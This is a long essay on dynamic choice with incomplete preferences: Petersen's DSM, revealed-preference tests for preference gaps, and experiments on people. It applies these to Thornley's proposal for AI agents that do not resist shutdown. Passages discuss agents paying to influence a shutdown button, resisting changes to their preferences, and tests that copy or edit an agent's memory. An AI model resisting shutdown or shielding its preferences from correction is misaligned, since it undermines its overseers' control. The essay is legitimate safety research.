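Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz to predict what a sophisticated agent will do at a gap. The agent considers each choice it might make at the gap, solves the rest of the tree on that assumption, and compares the solutions. Petersen shows that the procedure isn't always enough with Strong Maximality alone, because the agent compares options a few at a time.

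The example of the three students shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the teacher first decides whether to give the prize to Carol and, if not, chooses between Ann and Bob. Working backwards, the teacher would choose Ann over Bob, so the first decision is between Carol and Ann. They are unranked, so Carol seems acceptable. A comparison of all three at the start would have excluded Carol, and DSM makes the agent take that comparison into account. With DSM, Petersen's result for sophisticated agents holds even if the probability of an event depends on what the agent will do later, for example when somebody predicts the agent's choice and rewards the agent for it.

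Still, these agents are naive or sophisticated in an unusual sense. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) studies the requirement that the best solution to a decision tree shouldn't depend on any larger tree that contains it. DSM violates this requirement. The agent may take B or A− if that choice is the whole tree, but only B if it faces the same choice after losing A. An ordinary naive agent that considered only its remaining options could take either in both cases.

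Working backwards doesn't remove the need for clause (b). *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) shows that backward induction works for maximality when an agent has imprecise probabilities. In the souring tree, this method first keeps both B and A− as possible endings, then drops A− when it compares whole plans at the start. This identifies the right plans, but the agent still needs clause (b) to stop it from considering B and A− afresh when it reaches the second swap.

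DSM does differ from resolute choice in what the agent has to remember. Suppose an agent accepts the first swap in the sweetening tree and plans to keep B. A resolute agent must then refuse A+ at the second swap. Under DSM the agent may take A+, since that plan was also acceptable at the start. It has to remember which plans were acceptable, but it needn't stick to the one it picked.

Sylvester Kollin, who took notes on McClennen's book, observes that "resoluteness" sometimes means an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to the wider sequence of choices. DSM requires only the sensitivity, so it avoids Gustafsson's objection to following a plan against one's preferences. But it is still open to his objection that an option the agent can no longer have is irrelevant, because clause (b) excludes A− by comparing it with A.

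Petersen has since returned to the problem in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he writes that Aumann's rejection of completeness can conflict with the common view that rational choices should be consistent over time, even in mundane decisions where the agent's preferences never change. He characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences in this setting. By that standard, binding the agent to a single plan would be unnecessarily strict, because it would forbid a harmless change from B to A+ in the sweetening tree.

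## What a path of choices shows about preferences

Petersen's reply to Wentworth is about what an agent could have chosen, but an observer sees only the choices it made. What the observer can learn about the agent's preferences depends on whether they see only one path through one decision tree or can also find out what the agent would do in other situations.

### A single path

If an observer knows nothing about an agent's preferences in advance, some complete ranking will always explain the path the agent takes. The observer can put the outcome the agent reached at the top and tie all the others below it. An agent that ends the souring tree with B then looks like one that ranks B highest. Even an agent that ends with A− fits a ranking that puts A− above both A and B. That ranking isn't a completion of the agent's preferences, because it reverses the agent's preference for A over A−, but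 the observer has no evidence of that preference.

A roundabout path of trades doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are incomplete. In an exchange with a critic, Thornley described an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. He thought that no agent with complete preferences would do this. The critic answered that an agent that ranks A highest could, because it need not take the shortest route to A. The critic is right if the agent loses nothing by trading and knows it can get A back.

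The recipe works less neatly when chance is involved, because an agent may reach an outcome through bad luck. But a ranking that ties every outcome still fits, since an agent indifferent between all outcomes may take any step. Under uncertainty, choices also depend on the agent's beliefs. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen compares inferring preferences from a choice under uncertainty to solving one equation in two unknowns. Someone who turns down a job in an orchestra may prefer accounting, or may think the orchestra is about to close.

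A single path never reveals a preference gap. Evidence of a gap has to rule out every complete ranking, including the one that ties all the options. An agent with that ranking could make any choice, so observed choices can't rule it out, however many there are. Some of the evidence has to show that there is something the agent would not choose.

### Three menus

Now suppose the observer can find out which options are permissible from several sets, or menus, when the agent has no history.

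| Menu | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| A, A−, B | A and B (the observer may not know about A−) |
| A−, B | A− and B |
| A, A− | only A |

Under maximality, an agent with a gap between B and both versions of A fits all three rows. No agent with a complete and transitive ranking does. For such an agent, the permissible options are those at the top of its ranking of the menu, so the rows have these consequences:

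1. Both options are permissible from {A−, B}, so the agent ranks A− and B equally.
2. Only A is permissible from {A, A−}, so it ranks A above A−.
3. By transitivity, it ranks A above B.
4. B is then impermissible from {A, A−, B}, which contradicts the first row.

The last row gives the evidence of something the agent wouldn't choose. If the observer also knew that A− was impermissible from the full menu, the first two rows would be enough, because B would have to be both better than A− and equally good.

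The agent's choices here violate a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called "property beta". It says that if two options are both permissible from a menu, adding more options must leave both permissible or neither. A− and B are both permissible from {A−, B}, but adding A rules out only A−. The agent still satisfies Sen's property alpha, which says that an option permissible from a large menu must stay permissible from any smaller menu that contains it.

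Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok built a theory on this kind of evidence in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006). In standard revealed preference theory, a chosen option is at least as good as everything the agent passed up. Eliaz and Ok conclude only that the agent did not prefer any of the other options to the one it chose. Under their weaker consistency condition, an option Y on a menu must be permissible if, for every option X the agent may choose from that menu, there is some menu containing X from which it may choose Y. In the table, the agent may choose A− when B is available but not when A is, so it can exclude A− from its permissible choices on the full menu without being inconsistent.

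This approach also distinguishes gaps in preference from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, swapping one for the other never affects what else it may choose. B and A− cannot be swapped this way, because A rules out A− but not B.

Petersen gives an example with two menus. An agent that may take A+ or B from {A+, A, B} might be indifferent between A+ and B. If it also prefers B+ to B, indifference would imply that it prefers B+ to A+, so it would have to take B+ from {A+, B, B+}. But an agent with gaps between all versions of A and all versions of B may still take A+. Anyone who inferred indifference from the first menu would then be wrong about the second.

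But choices from the three menus don't prove that the agent has a gap, because its tastes might be changing. For example, it might draw one of three complete rankings at random before each choice: B ≻ A ≻ A−, A ≻ B ≻ A−, or A ≻ A− ≻ B. Over many trials, it would then choose both A and B from the first menu, both options from the second, and only A from the third, as an agent with a gap might.

Cailloux and Destercke would count this as incompleteness anyway. They define a preference as an attraction that lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context, so someone whose ranking keeps changing has no preference. They also quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who attributed people's inconsistent choices to "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process." On a definition that allows momentary preferences, the same person has a series of complete rankings.

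### Two meanings of "representable"

Thornley and his critic disagreed about whether an agent that follows the Caprice Rule behaves like one with complete preferences. The critic thought it did, and later explained this to mean that someone who knew the agent's beliefs about the world could take any single sequence of its actions and construct a utility function that would have produced that sequence.

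By Thornley's stricter definition, an agent is representable as having complete preferences only if a single ranking accounts for what it would do in every tree, with the options described the same way throughout. If the professor with circular preferences resolves to keep A and does so, that path fits a ranking with A at the top. But the professor would take C over A if those were the only two options, so a single ranking that covered both cases would have to put A above C and C above A.

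*There are no coherence theorems* presents the coherence argument as starting from the premise that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be "represented as maximizing expected utility." If the representation only has to fit one sequence of actions, every agent can be represented this way, including one that trades A for B and B for A−, so the conclusion that advanced agents will be representable is true but uninformative. If one ranking has to fit the agent's choices across all decision trees, the conclusion is substantial, but an agent can avoid losses without meeting that requirement.

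A critic in the discussion of Petersen's post accepted that incomplete preferences help predict an agent's choices but doubted that they help design an agent. If an agent with complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, the critic suggested, we should "just build that complete agent." Petersen had already observed that anyone can rationalise a decision after the fact and that predicting it is the hard part.

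His point also applies to design, because a designer has to choose the ranking before knowing which path the agent will take. In the souring tree, the designer could draw the ranking at random and get the same distribution of outcomes as from an agent with a gap. In another tree, however, an agent that has drawn B ≻ A ≻ A− has to take B whenever it chooses from {A, B}, and would give something up to get B, while the agent with the gap can still choose either.

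### When a whole life is one tree

The critic's position is stronger if the agent only ever faces one decision tree. Thornley points out that for any single tree, some complete ranking of the end results fits the agent's behaviour. We could draw everything an agent might do in its life as one large tree, with a chance event wherever the world determines what happens next.

An example of Petersen's shows that this ranking may not carry over to the things that make up the end results. An agent chooses first from {A, B+} and then from {A+, B}, and keeps both picks. If it has gaps between all versions of A and all versions of B, it can end up with A and A+, B+ and A+, or B+ and B. It cannot end up with A and B, because it could have had A+ and B+ instead.

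If a complete ranking of the four items permitted all three of those results, A and B+ would have to be equally good, because swapping one for the other turns the first result into the second. A+ and B would also have to be equally good, because swapping them turns the second result into the third. But then B+ would be better than B, which is as good as A+, which is better than A, which is as good as B+, so B+ would be better than itself. An observer can therefore detect the gap within a single tree, provided that each item is worth the same whatever accompanies it and that the observer knows all the results the agent could have chosen.

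An observer who knows only the agent's plan can infer less about its preferences. Suppose a chance event will send the agent to one of the three menus from earlier, each with probability one third, and the agent compares whole plans before it finds out which. It will always plan to take A from {A, A−} and will never plan to take A− from the full menu, which leaves four plans.

| Choice from {A, A−, B} | Choice from {A−, B} | May the agent adopt the plan? | A completion that fits |
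|---|---|---|---|
| A | A− | Yes | A ≻ A− ≻ B |
| A | B | Yes | A ≻ B ≻ A− |
| B | B | Yes | B ≻ A ≻ A− |
| B | A− | No | None |

The agent rules out the last plan because the second is better. Both give B a third of the time, but the second gives A the rest of the time, while the last gives A and A− a third of the time each. Across the three remaining plans, the agent can still choose either A or B from the full menu and either option from {A−, B}, as the gap allows, but it never adopts the one combination of choices that would contradict every completion.

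The same thing happens in larger trees if the agent can toss coins to choose between plans. Each plan has a score on each of the two weightings of meaning and money, so we can plot it as a point on a graph. Because the agent can mix plans, the points fill a convex shape, and a plan that no other plan beats lies on its upper right edge. A straight line can touch the shape at that point without cutting through it. The slope of the line sets the weight of each score in an average, and no plan has a higher average than the one at that point. An agent with complete preferences and that average as its utility function could have chosen the same plan.

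If the agent foresees its whole life and compares whole plans, Wentworth is right that it behaves from the outset like some agent with complete preferences. Its own preferences don't determine which one, and a different decision tree could lead it to a different average. But observing the one life the agent lives wouldn't reveal this.

Thornley's ice cream example runs into the same difficulty. Suppose he chooses mint over pistachio on Monday, pistachio over mint with chocolate chips on Tuesday, and mint with chips over plain mint on Wednesday. No complete ranking fits these choices. But over Monday and Tuesday he ate mint and pistachio, when he could have had pistachio and mint with chips. Someone who planned the whole week and didn't care about the order of the flavours would have avoided this. His choices reveal the gap in his preferences only because they left him without the chocolate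 chips. People seldom plan their desserts a week at a time, so we can often find such gaps by watching what they choose. The gaps would be harder to find in an agent that plans further ahead.

### Including the past in the option

Thornley's stricter sense of "representable" depends on describing the options the same way throughout. If the description may include the agent's history, as the fine-grained account of resolute choice allows, one ranking can fit all of the agent's choices. The contradiction from the three menus also disappears if B chosen from two options counts as a different option from B chosen from three. Property beta then never applies, because no option appears on more than one menu.

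This method can make any agent's choices fit complete preferences. The professor's circular choices among contracts form a consistent ranking if we count "A when the alternative was C" and "A when the alternative was B" as different options. No pattern of choice could then count as evidence against complete preferences, so knowing that an agent has them would not help us predict what it will do next.

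In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed limiting such redescriptions by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Suppose the musician would find it humiliating to return to the old firm for less money. The humiliation is a reason for a preference, so returning is a different outcome from taking the same job as a newcomer. But if the only difference is that the musician once had a better offer, Gustafsson would say that the lost offer is a sunk cost and gives no reason for a preference. On his view, Broome's rule would make the two outcomes the same, and a person who treats them differently has no single ranking of outcomes.

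Broome's rule thus makes the description of behaviour depend on a judgment about what is rational, and philosophers disagree about the judgment that matters for trammelling. Someone who thinks that a past plan is a good reason to refuse A− could count the refusal as an ordinary preference between two different outcomes. An engineer who only wants to predict the agent doesn't have to settle what is rational. For that purpose, a description that includes history is useful if it lets the engineer predict choices the agent hasn't yet made, without having to add a new distinction after each one.

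### Refusing to pay

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth suggests a test for gaps in an agent's revealed preferences that doesn't rely on seeing the agent choose both options. He argues that the agent has such a gap if, across enough pairs, it won't spend resources to move between two kinds of outcome, in either direction, but will spend them to get a better outcome of the same kind. He had in mind an agent that spends nothing to influence whether anyone presses its shutdown button, but the test works for any options.

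Suppose an agent refuses to pay 10 cents to swap A for B, and again to swap B for A+, but pays 90 cents to swap A for A+. If its preferences were complete and it valued money consistently, the first refusal would mean that B is worth at most 10 cents more to it than A, and the second that A+ is worth at most 10 cents more than B. A+ would then be worth at most 20 cents more than A, so the agent wouldn't have paid 90.

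Wentworth and Lorell point out that even a utility maximiser might want a small incentive to trade, so refusing a single tiny fee shows very little. The test reveals a gap only if the agent pays more for the improvement than the total of the two fees it refused.

This test is more robust to changing tastes than the three menus are. An agent that draws a new complete ranking before each choice would usually pay something for whichever option it currently ranked higher. So if an agent reliably refuses to pay to swap either option for the other, its tastes aren't simply fluctuating between a strong preference for one and a strong preference for the other.

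But an agent that plans across all the offers might not pass. Suppose the three offers are equally likely, and the agent settles its responses before it learns which one it will get. If it plans to refuse the first two and accept the third, it has a one-third chance each of ending up with A, B or A+, and a one-third chance of paying 90 cents. If it plans to accept the first two and refuse the third, its chances of A, B and A+ are the same, but it has a two-thirds chance of paying only 10 cents. With narrow enough gaps, it prefers the second plan, so its behaviour no longer reveals the gap. Wentworth and Lorell expect a capable agent to commit itself to these trades.

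An agent with the very wide gaps in its preferences that Thornley wants could still pass. Under the cheaper plan, it sometimes gets B with a 10 cent fee when it could have had B for free. If no saving with A or A+ can make up for a loss with B, the agent doesn't prefer the cheaper plan and may keep refusing. An agent that knows it will meet only one of the three offers could also refuse, because it has nothing to gain by planning for the other two.

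Wentworth came to see his disagreement with Petersen as being about a possible difference between the preferences DSM takes as input and the preferences the agent's choices reveal. He wanted to know whether a capable agent that followed DSM would still have a gap in its revealed preferences. Petersen replied that an agent's choices can reveal a gap, reveal that there is none, or do neither. He expected his results on how much stays open to help, but had not yet worked out how DSM combines with the rest of Thornley's proposal.

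### Looking for gaps in people

Economists have tried to find preference gaps in people without waiting for them to lose something. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question several times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated. A large majority changed their answers. They knew the question was the same, so they can't have just forgotten what they had said, and their tastes are unlikely to have changed within moments. Some paid for a coin toss to decide for them.

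Someone who chooses an even chance of two gambles over either gamble alone seems undecided, but might be hedging. A person with complete preferences can rank the even chance above both gambles, although expected-utility theory doesn't allow this. Halevy and colleagues designed their tests to distinguish indecision from hedging.

Other researchers let people avoid the choice. Cailloux and Destercke describe a proposal by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer to count two options as incomparable for someone who will pay a small price to postpone choosing between them. They also mention work by Deparis and colleagues, who allowed people to say that they couldn't compare two options. Paying to postpone is more convincing than saying so, because the person gives something up. But a person with complete preferences might also pay to wait if they expected to learn more about the options. Karni and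 Vierø (2022) design payment schemes that give people an incentive to report truthfully how incomplete their preferences are, with separate measures for their beliefs and their tastes.

In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) ask what we can learn from much less information, when each person makes only one choice and we see only the totals for each option. In their model, each option has a range of utilities for each person. A person prefers one option if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's, and can't compare the two if the ranges overlap.

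When people choose between two options, the share who choose each one is only an upper bound on the share who prefer it. If 60% choose the first option, at most 60% prefer it and at most 40% prefer the second, so everyone may have a preference or no one may. The same problem applies to a single path of one agent's choices. Beresteanu and Rigotti get past it by looking for something that affects what people choose but not what they prefer.

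Beresteanu and Rigotti used the order of names on the ballot to study two contests in the 2018 Ohio Supreme Court elections, using Lorain County's results. Officials rotated the order of the candidates from one precinct to the next, and the ballot didn't mention the candidates' parties.

| Candidate | Estimated share when listed first | Estimated share when not listed first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
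| Donnelly, against Baldwin | 67.5% | 64.9% | 2.6 points |
| Stewart, against DeGenaro | 58.0% | 54.7% | 3.3 points |

Anyone who preferred Donnelly would have voted for Donnelly in either position, so at most 64.9% of voters in that contest preferred Donnelly. By the same reasoning, at most 32.5% preferred Baldwin, which leaves at least 2.6% with no preference. In the other contest, at least 3.3% had no preference.

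Many more people, about a quarter of the 116,231 who turned out in the county, skipped each of these contests, although over 98% voted for governor. Beresteanu and Rigotti think it plausible that those who skipped a contest couldn't compare the candidates. If so, at least 27% of those who turned out lacked a preference in the first contest, and at least 29% in the second. But people may also skip a contest because they don't know the candidates and would rather leave the decision to better-informed voters.

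The ballot result doesn't establish that anyone had a preference gap, because the order could also have swayed voters who were exactly indifferent between the candidates. Beresteanu and Rigotti exclude this by assuming that exact indifference almost never happens. That assumption is common in models of choice but strange for voters who may not have heard of either candidate. The order might also change some voters' preferences, if they take the first position as a sign of merit. The method allows for this as long as the order changes choices more than it changes preferences.

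The figures are also rough. Beresteanu and Rigotti leave questions of statistical error for later work. Across the whole state, the average advantage of being listed first was rather small, and in some counties it was negative. They suspect they have left out some relevant differences between counties.

Another of their results is closer to the test that separates gaps from indifference. Suppose a campaign makes one option slightly better for everyone. If everyone has complete preferences, that option can't lose support, because anyone who chose it before or was indifferent now prefers it. But if many people have gaps, a small improvement leaves them free to choose either option, and more of them may choose the other one next time. So if support fell after such an improvement, and nothing else had changed, indifference couldn't explain it.

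A voter with a gap isn't obviously making a mistake by following the order of the names. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), a commentary on work by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, argues that the usual rule against letting the description of the options influence a choice presupposes complete preferences. If a person's preferences permit either option, an irrelevant detail can settle the choice without leading them to choose anything they consider worse.

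### Summaries of choice and states of mind

How we should interpret this evidence depends on what a preference is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms for expected utility include completeness, based utility on what they called "the immediate sensation of preference." On that view, a preference is something in the mind, and choices are only evidence of it, which may be poor. An economist who treats preferences as a summary of choices doesn't take the choices as evidence of anything further.

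The musician gave up accounting and now turns it down at a dollar less. If preferences summarise the choices a person has actually made, the musician prefers music to the lower-paid accounting job, and there is no gap between them. If preferences summarise what a person would choose from any menu, whether there is a gap depends on what the musician would have done without that history. If preferences are judgments, the musician has a gap as long as comparing the two jobs produces no ranking. That could be true even of someone who always picks music, perhaps out of habit.

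Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that the case for complete preferences and the case for transitive ones rely on different ideas of preference. Choices are trivially complete, but they needn't be transitive. Someone with incomplete preferences might choose B over A, A− over B, and A over A−. Their judgments can still be transitive, because they don't rank B against either version of A.

Mandler showed that choices that seem to reveal circular preferences needn't lead to loss, for example if people keep what they have whenever they can't rank it against an alternative. An observer who assumes that every choice reveals a preference might conclude that the person was irrational. One who treats the choices as evidence of judgments could explain them by a gap in the person's preferences, but would then have to say how that gap differs from habit, hedging or a change of mind.

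## When acting as if complete becomes a change of preferences

An agent that gave up A for B and now refuses A− may be keeping to a plan, or it may have come to prefer B to A−. The refusal looks the same either way, so telling the two apart requires changing the agent's circumstances and seeing whether it still chooses B over A−.

### Four tests

Suppose the agent is a piece of software that its makers can copy, restart and edit. They could run four tests:

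- A fresh choice: offer B or A− in an unrelated decision tree where A was never available.
- A fee: give the agent an even chance of B and A−, and see whether it pays a little to make B more likely.
- Erased memory: delete the agent's record of having given up A, then offer B or A−.
- New pairs: offer options the agent has never met, and see whether it ranks them as something that preferred B to A− would.

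Soares, Wentworth and Lorell expect a capable agent to fill the gaps in its preferences in advance, and a filled gap should show up in all four tests. Thornley and Petersen both think the agent refuses A− only because it could have had A. They disagree about whether to call this trammelling, but they predict much the same behaviour.

| Test | If the agent has filled the gap with a preference for B | If only its past restricts it |
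|---|---|---|
| Fresh choice | Always B | Either, if it treats the new tree as separate |
| Fee | Pays if the fee is low enough | Need not pay |
| Erased memory | Always B | Either |
| New pairs | Ranks some of them to fit | Ranks none of them |

The fresh choice between A− and B may not show whether the agent's preferences have changed, because Thornley's backward-looking policy applies indefinitely. An agent that has ever turned down A must refuse A− from then on, even in an unrelated decision tree. It would therefore choose B every time, even if its preferences hadn't changed. Petersen's rule for surprises has a similar effect. Erasing the agent's memory of A avoids this problem.

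An AI agent might store its preferences in notes that it keeps between tasks, so erasing all the notes would delete a real preference along with the history. The makers should erase only the record of the swap. If the agent then goes back to taking either option, any preference it had for B depended on the remembered path, as on McClennen's early view of plans, and its preferences had not really changed.

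The makers also need a baseline, because the agent may always have picked B over A− out of habit. They can run the same tests on a copy saved before the first swap. Some existing agents would make a good baseline. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to make each available game length equally likely. These agents start out choosing at random between lengths, so a later bias towards one length would stand out.

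The fee distinguishes a preference from a habit. After choosing B a hundred times, an agent might keep choosing it even with its memory erased, but refuse to pay anything for it. Its preferences have changed by Thornley's behavioural definition, which counts reliable choice as preference, but if the definition includes willingness to pay, only its way of breaking ties has changed. The makers should charge the fee after erasing the agent's memory, since an agent that cares about keeping to its plans might pay to avoid breaking one.

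The clearest evidence of a real change would therefore be an agent that, after losing its record of A, pays to get B instead of A−, even though an earlier copy of it would not have paid.

### How far a new preference reaches

If an agent gains a preference for B over A−, then by transitivity it must also prefer anything better than B to A−, and prefer B to anything worse than A−. It may still be unable to rank B against A.

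The change may go further if it comes from a shift in what the agent cares about. The person torn between accounting and music gives meaning a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a year in an orchestra convinces them that the weight should be at least 0.5. Music now beats lower-paid accounting by 5 to 4.5 at a weight of 0.5, and by 6 to 3.6 at 0.6. The shift also affects jobs they have never considered. A library job that scores 8 for meaning and 3 for money has an overall score of 5 at a weight of 0.4 and 6 at 0.6, while accounting scores 6 and 4, so there used to be a gap between them. Now that the weight is at least 0.5, the library job wins by 5.5 to 5 at 0.5 and by 6 to 4 at 0.6.

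A person who merely remembered giving up accounting would have no new opinion about the library. They would refuse accounting at any lower salary, even one nobody had offered before, but their history already explains those refusals. The test of new pairs therefore works only on pairs where the history doesn't already determine the choice.

Completions also differ in how much they change the agent's choices. The economists Nishimura and Ok look for the complete ranking that best approximates an incomplete one, in the sense that its choices differ least in total from those of the incomplete ranking. For A, A− and B, we can measure this difference by going through every menu and counting the options that one ranking permits and the other doesn't.

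| Completion | Menus on which its choices differ from the agent's | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| A ~ B ≻ A− | {A−, B} | 1 |
| A ≻ A− ~ B | {A, B} and {A, A−, B} | 2 |
| B ≻ A ≻ A− | All except {A, A−} | 3 |
| A ≻ B ≻ A− | All except {A, A−} | 3 |
| A ≻ A− ≻ B | All except {A, A−} | 3 |

The closest completion is one of the two that fit the path to B. An agent that adopted it would change its behavior only when choosing between B and A−. Someone who tested the agent on A and B, the pair it first chose from, would conclude that nothing had changed.

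### Filling gaps one choice at a time

The commenter who objected that the Caprice Rule gradually completes an agent's preferences called this process "lazy", in the programming sense of putting off a calculation until its result is needed. On this view, the agent doesn't mind filling gaps in its preferences now because it expects to fill them eventually. Thornley thought this might take a very long time or never finish.

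In a larger example, an agent ranks ten versions of A from best to worst and does the same for ten versions of B, but has a gap between every A and every B, making 100 gaps. If the agent learned a preference from each arbitrary choice, and the choices came in the right order, it could fill all the gaps in at most 19 choices, just as 19 comparisons are enough to merge two sorted lists of ten.

An agent that follows the backward-looking policy and gives up A5 for B5 must refuse A6 to A10 from then on. That one choice settles how it chooses between any of those five and any of the ten versions of B, which is 50 pairs. Giving up A1 would settle 90 pairs and giving up A10 would settle none, with an average of 45 over the ten versions of A. The narrowing can thus be faster than Thornley suggests if the agent often gives up good options, although the pairs that include A1 remain unsettled unless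 it also turns down a good version of B.

A learned preference settles different pairs than a remembered choice does. If the agent came to prefer B5 to A5, transitivity would also rank every option from B1 to B5 above every option from A5 to A10, 30 pairs in all. Two choices would distinguish this agent from one that only remembers what it turned down. Between A5 and B5, the agent with the learned preference must choose B5, while the one that remembers may take either. If both agents lose B5 through no choice of their own and have to pick A6 or B10, the agent that remembers must take B10, because A6 is worse than A5, which it turned down. The agent with the learned preference may take either.

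The second case is odd when applied to a person. The musician's orchestra folds, and the only work available is accounting for a dollar less than before or busking for almost nothing. The policy requires the musician to busk, whereas someone who had merely come to prefer the orchestra to accounting could go back to accounting. Thornley excludes such cases by assuming that the agent has foresight, but they show that the policy doesn't add preferences one by one.

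### Would an agent protect its gaps?

Thornley rejected the commenter's explanation of why the agent doesn't mind filling the gaps in its preferences. His own explanation, which was the reason for his earlier concession, was that a filled gap never leads to a choice the agent now disprefers. This is easy to prove for a single choice between outcomes that are certain. Suppose a completion puts X at the top of a menu. If the agent had originally preferred another option on the menu to X, the completion would have kept that preference, and X wouldn't be at the top. So the agent's old preferences already permitted X.

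Once the agent has gained a preference for A over B, it has a reason to keep that preference, because reopening the gap between them might lead it to choose B. If training or accident sometimes fills gaps and sometimes opens them, the agent will resist only the changes that open them, so its preferences will tend to become more complete over time.

New information can also close a gap. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley accepts that some gaps depend on uncertainty and would close as the agent learned more. He denies that all do, since a person can know everything about how two ice creams taste and still not rank them. He expects gaps to persist despite new information if agents acquire those gaps in training environments where they know exactly what each action leads to.

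Thornley also suggests that his proposal could give agents a reason to leave their preferential gaps unfilled. He wants them to compare gambles separately for each kind of outcome. With A and B, an agent would prefer one gamble to another if it does at least as well given some version of A, at least as well given some version of B, and better in at least one of these cases. Filling a gap probably uses some time or computing power. That makes the versions of A and B slightly worse, and Thornley thinks filling the gap doesn't otherwise improve either, so the agent would prefer not to fill it.

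Wentworth and Lorell's trades are a problem for this suggestion. In the earlier numerical example, committing to swaps in both directions raises the chance of A+, given some version of A, from 20% to 80%, and changes nothing given B. The principle therefore favours the commitment if the swaps have no downside, but favours neither option if they make B slightly worse. A planning agent could make the same trades without altering its preferences, but the loss from filling a gap deters the agent from filling it only when it has nothing to gain by doing so.

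Thornley attributes a contrary argument to Timothy Luke Williamson, a decision theorist at Columbia University. Williamson's argument is that agents will often prefer to keep the gaps in their preferences, because a new preference also affects their choices between other options, sometimes in ways that look bad by their present standards. Thornley had heard a short version in 2023 and wasn't convinced.

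The argument fails when outcomes are certain, as the proof above shows, but it works for some gambles. Suppose an agent has the very wide gaps Thornley wants, and a coin toss will give it A or B. Someone offers to raise the chance of A to 90% for ten cents. With its current preferences, the agent refuses, because it would end up ten cents poorer whether it got A or B. If it came to prefer A to B, it would pay. The agent can foresee that this would waste money by its current standards, so it has a reason to avoid acquiring the preference.

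Filling the gap with indifference wouldn't help. If the agent ranked A and B equally, it would have to rank A+ above B, and would then give something up to make A+ more likely than B. No complete ranking based on expected utility can keep all of this agent's present preferences between gambles. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen makes the related point that an agent needs gaps in its preferences if it is never to care about shifts in probability between outcomes of different kinds.

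Ordinary gaps get less protection. For the person with two weightings, an even chance of accounting and music scores 5 and 5. Suppose they give up 0.1 of the money score to raise the chance of accounting to 90%. The new gamble scores about 5.7 and 4.2, better on one weighting and worse on the other. If they settled on any single weighting in their range, they would never choose a gamble that scores worse on both original weightings.

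They could still go wrong by filling their gaps one at a time, with no common weighting of money and meaning. Suppose they choose 10 units of money over 11 of meaning at work, and 10 units of meaning over 11 of money at home. Each choice falls within a gap, but the two choices together yield 10 units of each. They would have reason to regret this, because the opposite choices would have yielded 11 of each.

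Thornley thus conceded more than he needed to about the agents he wants to build. An agent that gave up its wide gaps would make choices it now disprefers, if it expected somebody to offer it ways of shifting the odds. But this gives it a reason to avoid a new preference only if it would give something up to satisfy that preference. It loses nothing by habitually picking A, so it has no reason to resist the habit.

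### When choosing gives a reason

So far, a choice has changed preferences only as a side effect of training, learning or deliberate self-modification. Some philosophers think a person can give themselves a reason by choosing.

Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* starts from the assumption that we ought to choose the best option if there is one. This doesn't tell us what to do when options are incomparable, because then none is best. Joseph Raz held that in such cases we choose by exercising the will. In *Incommensurability and Agency* (1997), he argued that reasons usually make several options eligible without requiring any of them, and that we choose among those. A person who picks music over accounting needn't believe that reasons favoured music, and the choice doesn't show that they did.

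Ruth Chang gives the will a larger role, arguing in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. The musician may have had no more reason to choose music than accounting, but committing to music can give them more reason to play. Chang contrasts this with drifting, where someone takes an option without committing to it.

Two people could therefore make the same swap and end up with different preferences. If the musician drifted into the orchestra, they may still be unable to rank it against accounting at lower pay. If they committed themselves, they should turn down the accounting job even in an unrelated choice, pay something to stay in music, and perhaps favour other musical work they hadn't considered. An observer couldn't tell from the swap alone which had happened. But if the musician forgot making the commitment,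 Chang's new reason might disappear, even though nothing about music or accounting had changed.

Michael Bratman objected that similar accounts of intention let people bootstrap. If deciding to do something were enough to create a reason for it, a person could make a foolish choice reasonable just by making it. Chang limits this danger by allowing commitments to create reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the choice. The musician can't use a commitment to come to prefer the same job at a dollar less. Thornley places the same limit on trammelling, which can fill gaps in an agent's preferences but can't reverse existing ones.

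Chang's theory is about what people have reason to do, and an artificial agent's preferences may not follow its reasons. But the theory does show that a choice can lead to a real change even when the chooser has learned nothing new and was not mistaken about the options.

### Keeping what one already has

People often keep what they happen to own, perhaps because owning something changes what they prefer. In an experiment that Jack Knetsch published in 1989, some students received a coffee mug and could swap it for a chocolate bar, while others received the chocolate and could swap it for the mug. Of the 76 who started with a mug, 89% kept it, and of the 87 who started with chocolate, 90% kept it. A third group of 55 chose freely between the two, and 56% took the mug.

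Many economists and psychologists explain such results by saying that preferences depend on what a person has. On this view, a mug owner prefers the mug, but would have preferred the chocolate if they had received that first. Michael Mandler's *Status Quo Maintenance Reconsidered* (2004) argues that the owners' preferences might instead be stable and incomplete. If the owners can't rank the mug against the chocolate and keep whichever they have, both groups will refuse to swap, even though no one's preferences have changed.

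Charging for better odds would be more informative than offering a small bonus for swapping. An owner with a preference gap could also refuse a ten-cent bonus, since a small bonus may not be enough to make them prefer the other option. An experimenter could tell mug owners that a coin toss will decide whether they keep the mug or leave with chocolate, then offer to improve their odds of keeping the mug for a few cents. Owners who have come to prefer the mug should pay if the price is low enough, but those with a gap needn't.

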